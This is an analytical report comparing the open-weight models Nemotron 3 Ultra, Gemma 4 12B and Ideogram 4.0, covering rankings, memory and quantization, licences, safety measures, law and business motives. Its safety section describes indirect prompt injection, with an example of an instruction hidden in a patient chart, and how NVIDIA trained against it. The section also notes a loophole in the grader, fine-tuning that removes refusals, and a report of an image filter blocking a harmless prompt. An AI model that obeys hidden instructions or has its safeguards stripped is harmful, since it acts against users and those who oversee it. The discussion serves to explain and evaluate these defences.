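Design Arena's posts show that when Reve 2.0 took second place with a rating of 1,354, GPT-Image 1.5 was third, 34 points lower. That puts GPT-Image 1.5 at 1,320, ahead of Ideogram's 1,285. Unless the ratings had shifted a lot in between, Ideogram was third at best when it launched and fourth at best once Reve 2.0 arrived. Ideogram itself didn't claim second place on Design Arena and wrote that it trailed GPT and Gemini models there.

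In *Ideogram 4.0 drops as an open-weight model with native 2K resolution*, The Decoder tested the model with one standard prompt. Ideogram 4.0 easily beat Midjourney v8, was about level with Flux, and was worse than GPT-Image-2, Google's Nano Banana Pro and Luma's Uni-1.1. The Decoder cautions that the single prompt mainly tested whether a model can follow instructions and draw unlikely scenes such as a horse-riding astronaut. It didn't test lettering or layout, where Ideogram is strongest, so the result is weak evidence of the model's value to designers. The result does fit Arena's general ranking, in which closed models from OpenAI and Google were also ahead.

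### Where it stood in late 2026

Ideogram 4.0 had fallen to 20th place on Arena by autumn. Its rating had hardly changed, at 1,200 after almost 73,000 votes, but newer models had entered above it, including an open model from Alibaba with 1,225. The best closed model's rating had risen to 1,427, so voters would choose Ideogram's picture over the leader's about a fifth of the time, down from a quarter in June.

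Artificial Analysis also ranked Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1 first among open models and Ideogram 4.0 second. The table shows some of the open models on its autumn leaderboard.

| Model | Developer | Released | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | Alibaba | September 2026 | 1,035 |
| Ideogram 4.0, best setting | Ideogram | June 2026 | 1,011 |
| Ideogram 4.0, default | Ideogram | June 2026 | 1,003 |
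| FLUX.2 dev | Black Forest Labs | November 2025 | 1,000 |
| Ming-Image-0.1-Design | InclusionAI | September 2026 | 996 |
| Cosmos3-Super-Text2Image (agentic) | NVIDIA | May 2026 | 993 |
| Ideogram 4.0 Instant | fal | July 2026 | 983 |
| Cosmos3-Super-Text2Image-4Step | NVIDIA | July 2026 | 971 |

Alibaba's lead of 24 points is modest, and its model has a research licence, while Ideogram sells commercial licences for its model. Krea, another image company, has also released an open model, Krea 2, which scored 1,114 on Arena, well below Ideogram 4.0. On 29 November, Arena (2026) still listed Qwen-Image-2.1 as the best open model in its art category, where no open model made the top 15.

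Other companies have kept working on Ideogram 4.0 since its release. Besides fal's versions, Pruna AI sells five under the name P-Image-Ideogram, for $3 to $33 per thousand images. The $15 version is rated 997, only 14 points below Ideogram's $100 setting.

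## What hardware do the models need, and what do their licences allow?

Nemotron 3 Ultra needs a server with at least four of NVIDIA's large Blackwell GPUs, even after compression. Gemma 4 12B fits on a laptop with 16 GB of memory, but only when compressed. The 4-bit version of Ideogram 4.0 fits on a 24 GB graphics card. Anyone may use Nemotron 3 Ultra and Gemma 4 12B commercially for free. Ideogram's free licence covers only non-commercial use, although Ideogram announced open weights "under a commercial license" in its press release.

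### How much memory the weights take up

A GPU runs a model well only if the weights fit in its memory, and their size is easy to work out:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

At 16 bits per weight, Ultra's 550 billion weights take 1.1 TB (550 billion × 16 ÷ 8 bytes). NVIDIA's compressed version averages 5.03 bits per weight and takes 346 GB. The Ideogram row includes both of the model's image networks and the Qwen model that processes the caption.

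| Model | Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550B | 1,100 GB | 550 GB | 346 GB (at 5.03 bits) |
| Ideogram 4.0, all parts | 27B | 53 GB | 27 GB | 13 GB |
| Gemma 4 26B | 26B | 52 GB | 26 GB | 13 GB |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12B | 24 GB | 12 GB | 6 GB |

These figures are minimums, because a language model also needs memory for its record of each conversation. For Ultra, that record grows to 6.6 GB at a million tokens.

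NVIDIA (2026) recommends at least four B200 GPUs or eight of the older H100s for the compressed version of Ultra, and eight B200s for the 16-bit version. It puts the combined memory of eight B200s at about 1.5 TB, or nearly 190 GB each. Two B200s would be too few for the compressed version under NVIDIA's sample settings, which leave a tenth of each GPU's memory free. About 338 GB of their 375 GB would be usable, and the weights take up 346 GB. Four B200s have room for the weights and dozens of long conversations.

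NVIDIA also lists eight H200s as sufficient for the 16-bit version. At 141 GB each, they have 1,128 GB of memory in total, so the weights would leave almost no memory for conversations.

The compressed version saves H100 owners memory but no computation, because their chips can't do arithmetic in 4 bits. At launch they also couldn't run Ultra on TensorRT-LLM, the fastest of the three programs in Lambda's test, because it supported the model only on Blackwell chips.

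### The 16 GB laptop

Google promised that Gemma 4 12B would run on laptops with 16 GB of memory, but its announcement doesn't mention quantization. At 16 bits the weights take 24 GB, so the promise only works with a compressed version. At 8 bits they take 12 GB. On a laptop whose processor and graphics chip share memory, the operating system, other programs and the conversation would have to squeeze into the remaining 4 GB. At 4 bits there is plenty of room. (Real 4-bit files are a little larger than the table suggests, because they also store scale factors.)

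The announcement gives no scores for a compressed model either. Google's published results probably come from the 16-bit weights, so a laptop owner can't tell from them how much compression reduces quality.

The 4-bit version of Ideogram 4.0 needs an NVIDIA card and used about 16 GB in omkamal's test. The 8-bit version also runs on other makers' hardware, according to the model card, but it would take up about 27 GB if every part used 8 bits. A 24 GB card could still run it by moving Qwen out of the GPU's memory once Qwen has processed the caption, since the image networks don't use it again.

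### Compressing a finished model

NVIDIA trained Ultra largely with 4-bit arithmetic, but it still had to compress the finished 16-bit weights. It used post-training quantization, which rounds the weights without further training. A program first runs sample text through the model to measure how large its internal values get, then sets the scale factors accordingly. The whole process took about 45 minutes on 16 GPUs.

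NVFP4 stores each weight in 4 bits, but each block of 16 weights shares an 8-bit scale factor, which brings the average to 4.5 bits per weight. Ultra's average is higher still because NVIDIA kept some parts at higher precision. It reduced the experts that the router chooses between, which make up most of the model, to 4 bits. It reduced the shared experts and the large matrices in the Mamba-2 layers to 8 bits, and left the attention matrices, the draft network and the matrices that compress tokens for the experts at 16 bits.

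The team also tried different ways of choosing the scale factors. NVFP4 has no value between 4 and 6, so it is inaccurate for numbers slightly below the largest in a block. Suppose a block's largest weight is 12 and another is 9. The usual method picks a scale of 2, so 12 becomes 6, while 9 becomes 4.5, rounds to 4 and comes back as 8. With a scale of 3, the format stores the two weights as 4 and 3 and recovers both exactly. But the smallest non-zero value rises from 1 to 1.5, so more small weights round to zero.

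A method called Four-Over-Six picks the better of these two scales for each block. In NVIDIA's tests on an unfinished version of Ultra, it kept a median of 98.5% of the 16-bit version's scores, compared with 96.8% for the usual method. A third method, which directly minimizes the rounding error, did about as well as Four-Over-Six, at 98.4%. The usual method did better with fewer bits than with more, which suggests that differences of a point or two are mostly noise. But when NVIDIA also reduced the Mamba-2 matrices to 4 bits, Four-Over-Six kept only 84.7%, a drop too large to be mostly noise.

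### How few bits are enough?

NVIDIA then compared five budgets, again on an unfinished version, using seven tests and repeating most of them many times. The table shows the scores for four of the tests, in per cent.

| Bits per weight | Memory | Long documents (AA-LCR) | Humanity's Last Exam | GPQA Diamond | SciCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.85 | 333 GB | 62.3 | 24.2 | 84.7 | 43.8 |
| 5.03 | 346 GB | 64.7 | 24.8 | 84.3 | 43.9 |
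| 5.25 | 361 GB | 64.2 | 25.0 | 84.8 | 43.5 |
| 5.43 | 373 GB | 64.9 | 25.0 | 84.1 | 43.3 |
| 7.19 | 494 GB | 65.0 | 25.4 | 84.5 | 43.4 |

Only reasoning over long documents clearly suffered at the lowest bit budget. NVIDIA attributes the recovery between 4.85 and 5.03 bits to giving some of the more sensitive layers 8 bits. That makes sense if the Mamba-2 matrices were among them, because their errors can build up over a long text. The extra bits added 12 GB, which was well worth it for the improvement.

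NVIDIA concludes that using more than 5.03 bits brings no measurable benefit, although scores on Humanity's Last Exam rise by little more than a point over the whole range. A bigger limitation is that none of the seven tests had the model act as an agent, so the budget test could not have detected the two to three points that the finished 4-bit version lost on several agent tasks.

### Practising with rounded weights

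Quantization-aware training prepares a model for rounding. At each step, the program makes a rounded copy of the weights, computes the model's answer with that copy, and applies the resulting correction to the unrounded originals. Suppose the nearest available values are 0.5 and 1, and a weight of 0.74 rounds down to 0.5. If the model would do better with 1, training can raise the weight to 0.76, which rounds up. Training can also adjust other weights to compensate for the remaining errors.

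Rounding complicates training because a tiny change to a weight usually leaves its rounded value unchanged. The true gradient is therefore almost always zero and can't be used to adjust the weight. The standard workaround is to calculate the gradient as if the rounding had not happened.

The quantized Gemma 4 checkpoints in Mustar's follow-up post are of this type. They should lose less quality than checkpoints made by ordinary rounding to the same size, and laptop owners don't have to compress the model themselves. The method requires the developer to do an extra round of training, which is easier to justify for a model aimed at laptops than for one that already needs a server.

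### Renting or running

For most people, the alternative to buying a server is paying a host by the token. The four GPUs in Lambda's test produced about 12 million output tokens an hour, which would sell for about $29 at November's median price of $2.40 per million. Running Ultra privately therefore saves money only if four such GPUs cost less than $29 an hour and hundreds of requests keep them busy. A company with a handful of users would need another reason to run it privately, such as keeping its data in-house.

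### Two permissive licences

Nemotron 3 Ultra is licensed under OpenMDW 1.1 (Open Model, Data and Weights). The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that supports Linux and other open projects, released this version on 28 May, a week before Ultra came out. It also announced that NVIDIA would use this version for future Nemotron models.

*For Approval* (Dolan, 2026), a submission to the Open Source Initiative, includes the full text of Nemotron 3 Ultra's licence, which is about a page long. The licence lets anyone "deal in the Model Materials without restriction", under copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights. Those who pass on copies must include the licence and any copyright notices. People who sue someone for infringement by the model lose their rights to it, unless they were sued first. The licence places no limits on the model's output, so a company may use Ultra's answers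 to train a competing model. Providers of closed models often restrict what customers may do with their models' output.

NVIDIA gives Ultra's licence as OpenMDW 1.1, both in its description on a Hugging Face catalogue page for Dell servers and on its page for the 4-bit version. Dolan also lists Ultra among the models that use this licence. The label on the Dell catalogue page gives the older NVIDIA Open Model License, but it is almost certainly out of date. NVIDIA's free hosted trial has separate terms of service.

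Google released Gemma 4 12B under Apache 2.0, one of the most common open-source licences, which also allows free commercial use, modification and resale. Dolan, a senior vice president at the Linux Foundation, points out two differences. Apache 2.0 requires people who share a modified version to state what they changed, and its penalty for suing applies only to patent claims.

| | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Gemma 4 12B | Ideogram 4.0, free weights |
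|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | OpenMDW 1.1 | Apache 2.0 | Non-Commercial Model Agreement |
| Free commercial use | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training other models on the output | Allowed | Not mentioned | Not for competing products |
| Banned uses | None | None | Military, surveillance, biometric and others |
| The user's rights can end | After a patent or copyright suit | After a patent suit | At any time, on notice |

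None of the three developers promises that its model is free of other people's copyrighted material. Ideogram also requires users to cover its losses if someone sues over their use of the model.

### Ideogram's free and paid terms

The Ideogram (2026) agreement for the free weights allows people to use the model for research, private projects and charity. A business may test it internally but may not put it into a live system. The agreement also does not allow anyone to make pictures for a product that earns money or for its advertising, or to fine-tune the model for commercial use.

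Ideogram can end the agreement at any time by giving notice, without giving a reason, and the user must then delete the model and anything derived from it. Users therefore lose some of the independence that usually comes with having the weights. Ideogram can't switch off a downloaded copy, but using one after the agreement ends would be a breach.

Businesses have to pay for a licence. In July, Ideogram's *A frontier image model you can customize* offered a self-service one at $300 a month for companies that make 10,000 to 100,000 images a month on their own machines. It covers the same compressed weights that anyone can download. Full-precision weights, larger volumes and customer-facing products require an enterprise contract at a negotiated price. If $300 buys only 10,000 images, the licence costs $30 per thousand, before hardware costs. That is less than the $100 for Ideogram's best hosted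 setting, but four times the $7.50 that fal charges for its faster version.

The press release's phrase "under a commercial license" is therefore accurate only in that Ideogram sells such a licence. The release also describes this licence as suited to "being embedded inside a shipped product", but the $300 tier doesn't cover customer-facing products. Its argument for non-Chinese weights is aimed partly at defence contractors, although the free agreement and the licensing page both prohibit military use.

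The terms have also confused users. In *License is ambiguous*, a Hugging Face discussion, a user asks whether images made with the free weights may be used in a commercial video game. Ideogram's FAQ says the output can be used commercially, which suggests that they may. The licence agreement suggests that they may not, and it excludes any understanding outside its own text. Ideogram's plan comparison also lists commercial use of images as an extra for paying customers. The game's developer should assume that the answer is no and either buy a licence or use the hosted service.

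### What else came with the weights

NVIDIA released far more than the other two. Along with the four checkpoints, it published training recipes, practice environments for reinforcement learning and several new datasets, including 173 billion tokens of recent code from GitHub. These are useful even to people who don't run Ultra. For example, when NVIDIA added its new legal texts to the training of a much smaller Nemotron model, the model's average score on a set of legal tests rose from 64.6% to 74.7%.

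The released data is still incomplete. NVIDIA announces the release of "the training data" in its technical report, but promises only "major portions" of it on the model's download page. Brand and Lambert describe the vast majority of Nemotron's data as open. An outsider can study most of what the model learned from and reuse the methods, but can't repeat the training exactly.

Google published no training data with Gemma 4 12B. Ideogram released its model's weights and, under Apache 2.0, the code that runs them. Ideogram's press release promised a model card that documents the training data "in full". The card explains how the captions were written but doesn't identify the images or where they came from, so nobody can audit the model "end to end", although the press release promised that this would be possible.

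G7 ministers published a scale for such differences the same week, on 2 June. According to TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, it has four levels: open-source AI with open data, open-source AI, open weights and weights available. Gemma 4 12B would fall under open weights. Ideogram 4.0 would probably count only as weights available because of its restrictions, although the company's licensing page has a section headed "Why open source". Ultra's level depends on whether NVIDIA has disclosed enough about the missing data.

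If Ultra did qualify as open-source AI, it would be one of the few models that do. Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk surveyed 68 models in May, and none of the 40 that weren't closed reached either of the top two levels. He classed half of them as "open weights" and half as "weights available".

### Do software licences suit weights?

The Linux Foundation wrote OpenMDW because it considers software licences poorly suited to models. Those licences mainly give permission under copyright, which protects creative works, including programs. Dolan told TechTarget that a file of weights is basically data, with nothing in it that copyright covers. If so, a software licence may grant permission under a right that doesn't exist, while leaving unclear whether other rights apply, such as the protection some countries give to databases. A release also contains documents, code and sometimes training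 data, and different laws can apply to each.

The foundation's AI branch, LF AI & Data, had earlier recommended data licences for weights and software licences only for code. OpenMDW replaces these with a single licence. Brand and Lambert also accept that MIT and Apache 2.0 don't really apply to weights. Arcee AI's *Trinity is moving to OpenMDW-1.1* cites similar ambiguity as the reason for switching. *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (cross, 2026), a post on OpenMDW's own blog, counted 48 groups of models from 12 publishers under some version of the licence by the end of August.

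Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, disagrees. He told TechTarget that permissive software licences are fairly easy to apply to models, that companies already understand Apache 2.0, and that he sees no compelling reason to choose OpenMDW instead.

Fontana's view is more convincing for someone using Gemma 4 12B. Users don't need a copyright licence to copy the weights if nobody holds copyright in them, and Apache 2.0 gives permission if Google does. The licence also covers Google's patents. The main remaining risk is that Google might one day assert a database right or a trade secret over a file it has offered for public download, which seems unlikely.

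The uncertainty is a bigger problem for restrictive licences like Ideogram's. A company that owns no copyright in its weights can still hold people to an agreement they accepted, but it would have a weaker case against someone who got the file elsewhere. Ideogram tries to avoid this by making people accept its terms before downloading, and by stating that anyone who downloads or uses the model has agreed to them. Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning software, already offers an unaltered copy under the same terms but without the acceptance step. Courts would have to decide whether those terms bind everyone who downloads that copy.

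### The dispute over lawsuits

The most controversial part of OpenMDW 1.1 is the loss of rights after a copyright suit. The previous version applied this penalty only to patent suits. Dolan attributes the revision to feedback from corporate lawyers.

When Dolan submitted the licence for approval as open source on 13 August, Fontana (2026), in *For Approval*, objected within an hour. Many programmers believe that AI companies misused their code for training. Any of them who sues over a model under this licence loses the right to use the model and possibly any software released with it. Fontana couldn't think of an approved licence that removed rights so broadly. In a later message, he argued that the licence doesn't clearly define which materials belong together, so someone who sues over one model might lose the rights to others.

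Dolan replied that programmers could still sue and win full damages, and would only have to stop using the model they were calling illegal. He drew a lesson from SCO, a company that claimed Linux infringed its rights while still distributing it. He also named several older licences the Initiative had approved that have broad termination clauses, which weakens the claim that this clause is unprecedented.

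Pamela Chestek, a lawyer who opposes approval, pointed out that a company can infringe a patent without knowing that it exists, but copyright infringement requires copying. The clause could therefore protect a company that deliberately copied someone's work. Chestek (2026) added that this would be a problem even in a licence unrelated to AI.

Dolan is right that the clause doesn't take away anyone's claim. But he assumes that people who believe a model copied their work won't want to keep using it, which is doubtful for a business. A publisher might build its internal search system on Ultra and only later find its own books in the training data. It could sue, but it would have to replace the system first or run it without a licence. The more a company depends on the model, the more the clause discourages it from suing.

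Stefano Maffulli, another participant, thought the clause could benefit openness by giving some protection to developers who disclose their training data, since disclosure invites lawsuits that more secretive developers avoid. That protection could matter for a company that publishes as much data as NVIDIA. Chestek answered that the Initiative's job is to protect the open-source community, and that it should judge every licence by whether it serves that community.

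The discussion was still going on at the end of August. By then, Dolan had confirmed that he wanted the Initiative to judge OpenMDW as an ordinary software licence, with no special standard for AI. Any later revision to the licence would not affect people who already have Ultra, because a model keeps the licence text it was released with.

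## What safety measures came with weights that cannot be recalled?

NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra to handle harmful requests safely and to ignore hostile instructions hidden in documents, but its technical report and model cards give no scores for either. They also include no test of whether the model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or break into computers. Ideogram filtered its training images and offers screening that works only if the user sets it up. Google released Gemma 4 12B under a licence that doesn't prohibit any uses. People who have the weights can undo much of this safety work. The main laws on frontier models probably didn't require dangerous-capability tests of Ultra or Gemma.

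### What changes when the weights are public

Once someone has downloaded a copy of Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA can't fix faults in that copy, cut off a user who misuses it, or see the prompts people give it. NVIDIA can publish a better version, but nobody has to switch. With a closed model, the company can fix a fault for every customer at once and close the accounts of people who misuse it.

Deleting a model's original page would not remove copies made by others. Unsloth has a copy of Ideogram 4.0, and another Hugging Face user has duplicated the base model of Nemotron 3 Nano. Ideogram's right to end its licence comes closest to a recall, but ending it would only stop people who comply.

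Users can also fine-tune a model to remove behaviour that the developer added. Some users of Ultra and Gemma 4 12B won't need to, because NVIDIA and Google also published the base models, which haven't had the training that teaches a model to refuse. A base model's only protection is whatever came from filtering its training text.

### Teaching Ultra to refuse

NVIDIA started with about 45,000 English safety examples it had used for Nemotron 3 Super. Each pairs a prompt with a response that a model wrote to fit a policy for that kind of prompt. The examples also include reasoning about the safety guidelines, to train Ultra to reason about those guidelines before it answers.

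The team translated these examples into German, Spanish, French, Japanese, Italian and Chinese. It then translated them back into English and discarded those whose meaning had changed too much, about 10% to 15% in each language. It kept about 15,000 per language, which brought the total to roughly 135,000. This is a small part of the training, since NVIDIA used 3.7 million examples for ordinary mathematics problems alone.

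Ultra also supports Korean, Hindi and Brazilian Portuguese, but the safety set has no examples in those languages. Safety training in the other seven languages may carry over, but NVIDIA reports no test of this. It also doesn't report how often the finished model refuses harmful requests in English or mistakenly refuses harmless ones.

### Instructions hidden in documents

Agents face a danger that chatbots mostly don't, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. For example, a hospital employee might ask an agent to summarise a patient's chart, unaware that someone has hidden an instruction in the notes to alter the record. The agent reads the notes and the request as one stream of text, and may obey both.

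One of Ultra's teacher models specialised in resisting prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in the material a model reads. NVIDIA built practice tasks around documents such as chart notes, résumés and support tickets. In each task, the user's request needs only a tool that reads information, while the hidden instruction calls for a sensitive tool that changes something. The attacks aim to cause unauthorised actions, alter data, disrupt service or steal data. To make them difficult, NVIDIA had Nemotron 3 Super rewrite each hidden instruction until the smaller Nemotron 3 Nano followed it, and kept only the attacks that succeeded.

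The agent fails if it calls the attacker's tool with the details the attacker wanted. A program can check this without any judgement, so the teacher can't earn a reward merely by sounding cautious. But an agent would apparently pass if it called that tool with slightly different details, or revealed private data in its written answer. An attack that fools Nano may also be too easy for a model as large as Ultra.

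More seriously, NVIDIA gives no results. It reports how much the student learned from its teachers in coding, search, office work and several other areas, but not in this one. NVIDIA markets Ultra mainly for agents, so users have good reason to want that number.

Outside testers can measure how often an agent follows malicious instructions meant to divert it from the user's task. In September 2025, the US government's CAISI reported that agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. A similar figure for Nemotron 3 Ultra would be more useful than a description of its training.

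### No reported test of dangerous knowledge

None of the 35 rows in NVIDIA's main results table measures dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry or hacking. The appendix and the model cards for the 16-bit and 4-bit versions don't include any such test either. Good scores on GPQA and Terminal-Bench suggest general ability in science and at the command line, but they don't measure how much the model would help someone trying to cause harm.

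NVIDIA also worked to improve some of the relevant skills. Its list of training data includes several chemistry datasets and an in-house set on malicious code and the security of agents. The company doesn't explain what the model is meant to learn from the in-house set, which could well be defensive.

Safety tests of an open model should account for retraining, since users can retrain it. OpenAI ran such a test before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The retrained model was still weaker than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, and at most slightly better at biology than existing open models. OpenAI cited this in its decision to release the weights.

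That finding can't stand in for a test of Ultra, which is a much stronger model than gpt-oss-120b.

NVIDIA leaves much of the responsibility with the model's users. It asks developers to make sure that Ultra suits their industry and to deal with unforeseen misuse, and it advises against bypassing any guardrail without a similar replacement. The company's older Open Model License ended the rights of users who bypassed a guardrail this way, but under OpenMDW the warning is only advice.

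The cards refer to separate safety sheets for more detail. In the sheet for Nano's base model, NVIDIA reports using a guard model, which classifies text as safe or unsafe, to exclude potentially harmful data from training. If NVIDIA did the same for Ultra, this filtering would also protect Ultra's base model.

Companies can add a guard model. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Content Safety* (2026), released in March, checks whether a prompt, an accompanying image and the response are safe, and the small safety checker released with Ultra is similar. This is sensible for a bank or a hospital, which can choose its own rules, but someone who wants harmful answers can leave the guard out.

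### Gemma 4 12B

Google used to attach a Prohibited Use Policy to its Gemma models. The licence information for NVIDIA's March guard model still refers to that policy, presumably because NVIDIA built it on an earlier Gemma. Gemma 4 12B is released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which contains no list of forbidden uses. Such a list would have deterred companies that check licences, though not criminals.

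Google's 2025 technical report for Gemma 3, the previous generation, gives some evidence of how the company tests open models. Google said it ran internal tests for content that broke its policies, without any outside filter, and used multiple-choice questions to test the models' knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It judged that knowledge to be low.

This may no longer hold for Gemma 4 12B. It scores 78.8% on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, compared with about 41% for Gemma 3's 12B model, although part of the gain comes from reasoning before it answers. A model can get much better at science without learning anything about weapons, but the earlier result is too old to settle the question.

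Gemma 4 12B is small enough to retrain on one data-centre GPU with common memory-saving techniques, while retraining Nemotron 3 Ultra requires renting a cluster and knowing how to use it. Far more people could therefore alter Gemma, although Ultra is the more capable model.

### Ideogram's filters

Ideogram's *Safety*, a document published with the model's code, describes three measures. Before training, the company removed images in several "NSFW" categories (sexual and other content unsuitable for a workplace). After the main training, it trained the model further to make it less likely to produce such images, even when a prompt asks for them. The code can also send each prompt, and then each finished image, to Hive, an outside moderation company, and reject whatever Hive flags.

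The last measure depends on the user, who has to open an account with Hive and enter two keys. Without the keys, the software does no screening. Ideogram calls this an unsupported way to run the model, and expects anyone who serves it to others to use these filters or equally strong ones. But the first example command in Ideogram's instructions leaves out the keys, which appear only in a later section, so a newcomer who copies that command will run the model unscreened.

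Like the default prompt rewriter, Hive conflicts with Ideogram's promise of privacy, because the recommended setup sends all of a customer's prompts and pictures to another company. Running an equivalent filter locally would solve this but would take more work.

Ideogram gives no figures for how well any of these measures work. It mentions only NSFW content for the two that act on the model itself. It doesn't discuss fake photographs of real people or forged documents, which are an obvious concern for a model good at lettering. Hive's "unsafe categories" may include some of these.

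The measures inside the model can also block harmless requests. In the Hugging Face discussion *the pormpt "Photo of woman lying om grass" gets blocked*, shivshankar complained sarcastically that this prompt was rejected. Another user replied that such blocks had stopped after switching to structured prompts. This fits Ideogram's warning about plain prompts, but it is only two people's experience.

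Ideogram's licence adds legal limits. Anyone who passes on the model must include the agreement and impose at least the same restrictions on its use. Ideogram also says it may occasionally monitor public deployments, and it asks people to report violations by email. Monitoring and reporting could work against a careless website, but they will not reach someone who makes pictures at home and never publishes them.

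### How long do safeguards last?

Training a model to refuse changes its behaviour much more than its knowledge. The dangerous information usually remains in the weights, and a modest amount of further training can make it accessible again. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that even fine-tuning on harmless examples could weaken a model's refusals, so a company that adapts Ultra to its own documents should retest the model's safety afterwards.

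The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, concludes that safeguards are easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones, and that misuse is harder to prevent and trace because it can happen where nobody is monitoring. It also concludes that open models greatly benefit research and people with few resources.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data seems to give longer-lasting protection than adding safeguards after training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9B-parameter models from scratch on text without the material they had identified as related to biological threats. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of such material. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training,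 and showed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

This is the most encouraging result so far, but the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and an agent with web search can look it up. The filtered models were also much smaller than Ultra, which has 80 times as many parameters and trained on about 36 times as much text. A larger model may be able to work out more of what the filter removed.

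Ideogram's filtering of images before training follows the same principle, so it may be the company's most durable measure, but nobody has published a test of this.

### Should developers have to test before they release?

The main argument from supporters of stricter rules is that a release is permanent. A developer can withdraw a closed model the same day it proves dangerous, but with an open model the only chance to prevent harm is before the weights are released. These supporters therefore want developers to test for dangerous abilities before release, including after hostile retraining, and to keep the weights private if the results are bad.

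Opponents worry that if such rules let only a few companies distribute strong models, everyone else would have to accept those companies' prices, rules and judgement. In a 2023 joint statement organised by Mozilla, more than a thousand researchers and others warned that hurried regulation could concentrate power and harm competition. Open weights let universities and small companies study and build on models they could not afford to train. They also let outsiders find faults that a developer missed or hid.

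Much of the disagreement is about how much risk a release adds. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues for measuring this against what people can already do with closed models, other open models and the web. By that standard, Ultra probably added little risk in June, because anyone looking for a model to misuse could already download Kimi K2.6 or DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored higher.

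This comparison is weak because every developer can make it. Each release looks harmless beside the previous one, even as the models anyone can download become more capable. At some point a model may become dangerous, and a developer that never tested for this wouldn't know.

Requiring tests is also much less restrictive than banning releases. NVIDIA could have measured Ultra's knowledge of biological weapons, published a general summary and still given the weights to everyone. The tests would have cost little compared with training a 550B model. They could be a burden for a university or a start-up, so it makes sense to require them only for the most capable models. The concern about concentrated power is a much stronger objection to a ban than to required tests.

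### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts developers who publish weights under a free and open-source licence from some of the technical documentation, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. NVIDIA links to a "Public Summary of Training Content" from Ultra's model card, probably to meet this requirement. Ideogram's licence is unlikely to qualify for the exemption because it forbids commercial use.

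The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", whose developers must test them for serious dangers and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are open. The law presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ultra's pretraining took an estimated two-thirds of that. Ultra is probably below the threshold, since later training would have had to add half as many operations as pretraining to reach it, but NVIDIA publishes no total. To reach the threshold, Gemma 4 12B would have needed about 140 trillion tokens of training text, seven times as many as Ultra.

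California's SB 53, signed in 2025, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law makes no exception for open weights, but its threshold is about 15 times the compute used to pretrain Ultra, so Ultra alone would not bring NVIDIA under it.

Both laws use computation as a rough sign of danger, which becomes less reliable as training methods improve. By November, Alibaba's open Qwen3.8 27B scored higher than Ultra on the Intelligence Index. At that size, Alibaba could have trained it on 60 trillion tokens, three times as many as Ultra, and stayed below the EU's threshold.

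## Why did the companies release the weights, and whose work did they build on?

NVIDIA gave away Nemotron 3 Ultra mainly because free models increase demand for its chips. Ideogram uses free weights to attract customers for its paid licences and hosted service. Google's reasons are harder to establish, but Gemma probably brings business to its cloud. Chinese open models generated much of the text used to train Ultra to use tools, and Ideogram 4.0 needs one from Alibaba to process its captions. Up to December, there was no sign that American open models were taking users from Chinese ones.

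### What NVIDIA gains

NVIDIA earns nothing from downloads of Ultra, but it sells a ready-to-run package called NIM. The licence costs $4,500 per GPU per year, according to an August fact sheet from NVIDIA, or $18,000 a year for the minimum of four GPUs that Ultra needs.

The hardware matters more, because anyone who runs Ultra privately has to buy or rent those GPUs. Brand and Lambert point out that a healthy supply of open models increases interest in NVIDIA's chips. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Nemotron 3 Open Models To Power High-Efficiency Agentic AI* describes the strategy as a bet that demand for NVIDIA's hardware and software will grow as agents become more common.

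NVIDIA's own statements are less direct. NVIDIA's (2025) announcement of the Nemotron 3 family stressed transparency, lower costs and "sovereign AI", meaning AI that countries adapt to their own data, rules and values. The company suggested using closed models for the hardest reasoning and Nemotron for work that can be done more cheaply. The August fact sheet also bases the case for Nemotron on economics rather than on leading the rankings. That makes sense because NVIDIA's chips also run many rival models, so Ultra can be worth its cost to the company without beating Kimi K2.6.

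A sceptical essay, *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, also suggests a defensive motive. NVIDIA benefits if many companies train and run models and none is strong enough to develop its own chips. Google already designs its own, so a market with a few giant developers threatens NVIDIA more than one with hundreds of small ones. The essay presents this as a plausible benefit but gives no evidence that it guided NVIDIA's decisions.

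Ultra's training data fits the commercial explanation. NVIDIA included about 100,000 examples of writing, repairing and speeding up programs in CUDA, its own system for programming GPUs. An agent that writes good CUDA code gives developers another reason to stay with NVIDIA's chips.

On its November earnings call, the company said it had committed more than $100 billion over five years to its own data-centre and cloud capacity, according to Mint's *Nvidia launches Nemotron 4 as Jensen Huang returns as CEO*. The company expects a growing share of this to support training open models, though much of the capacity may serve other purposes.

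### Google's and Ideogram's reasons

Google keeps its strongest models, the Gemini series, closed and charges for them. A 12B model for laptops takes little business away from those. Google's April post about the Gemma 4 family promoted running it on Google Cloud, and the two smallest versions are for phones, where Google owns the Android system. Judging by how Google markets the models, Gemma seems to draw developers towards products that earn the company money.

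Brand and Lambert group Gemma with models from other big technology companies with mixed motives, but they explain only NVIDIA's and Alibaba's motives. They write that Alibaba uses its open models to sell its closed ones. Google could benefit in the same way if developers start with Gemma and pay for Gemini when they need something stronger.

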